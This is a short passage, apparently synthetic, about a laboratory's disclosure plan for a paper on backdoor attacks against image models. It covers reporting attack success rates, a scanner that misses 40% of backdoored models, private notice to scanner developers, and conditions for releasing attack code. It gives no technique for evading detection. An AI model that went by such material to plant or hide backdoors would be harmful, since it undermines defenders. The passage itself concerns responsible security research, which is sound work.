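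The paper includes the attack success rate, the accuracy on clean images and the results on detectors where the attack failed. It also reports that the scanner misses 40% of backdoored models, so that readers don't rely on it too much. The laboratory tells scanner developers which models the scanner misses, but leaves those details out of the paper because they would show an attacker how to avoid detection.

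If the reviewers reject the paper, the laboratory can still post it in August, the date the hubs have prepared for. If another group publishes equivalent code first, the laboratory might as well release its own to help people test their defences, since withholding it would protect hardly anyone. Otherwise, the laboratory waits until August 2028 and checks whether an independent team has confirmed the scanner's results and how many hubs run the scanner. If too few do, the laboratory keeps the code private and continues to test other teams' scanners on its own server.
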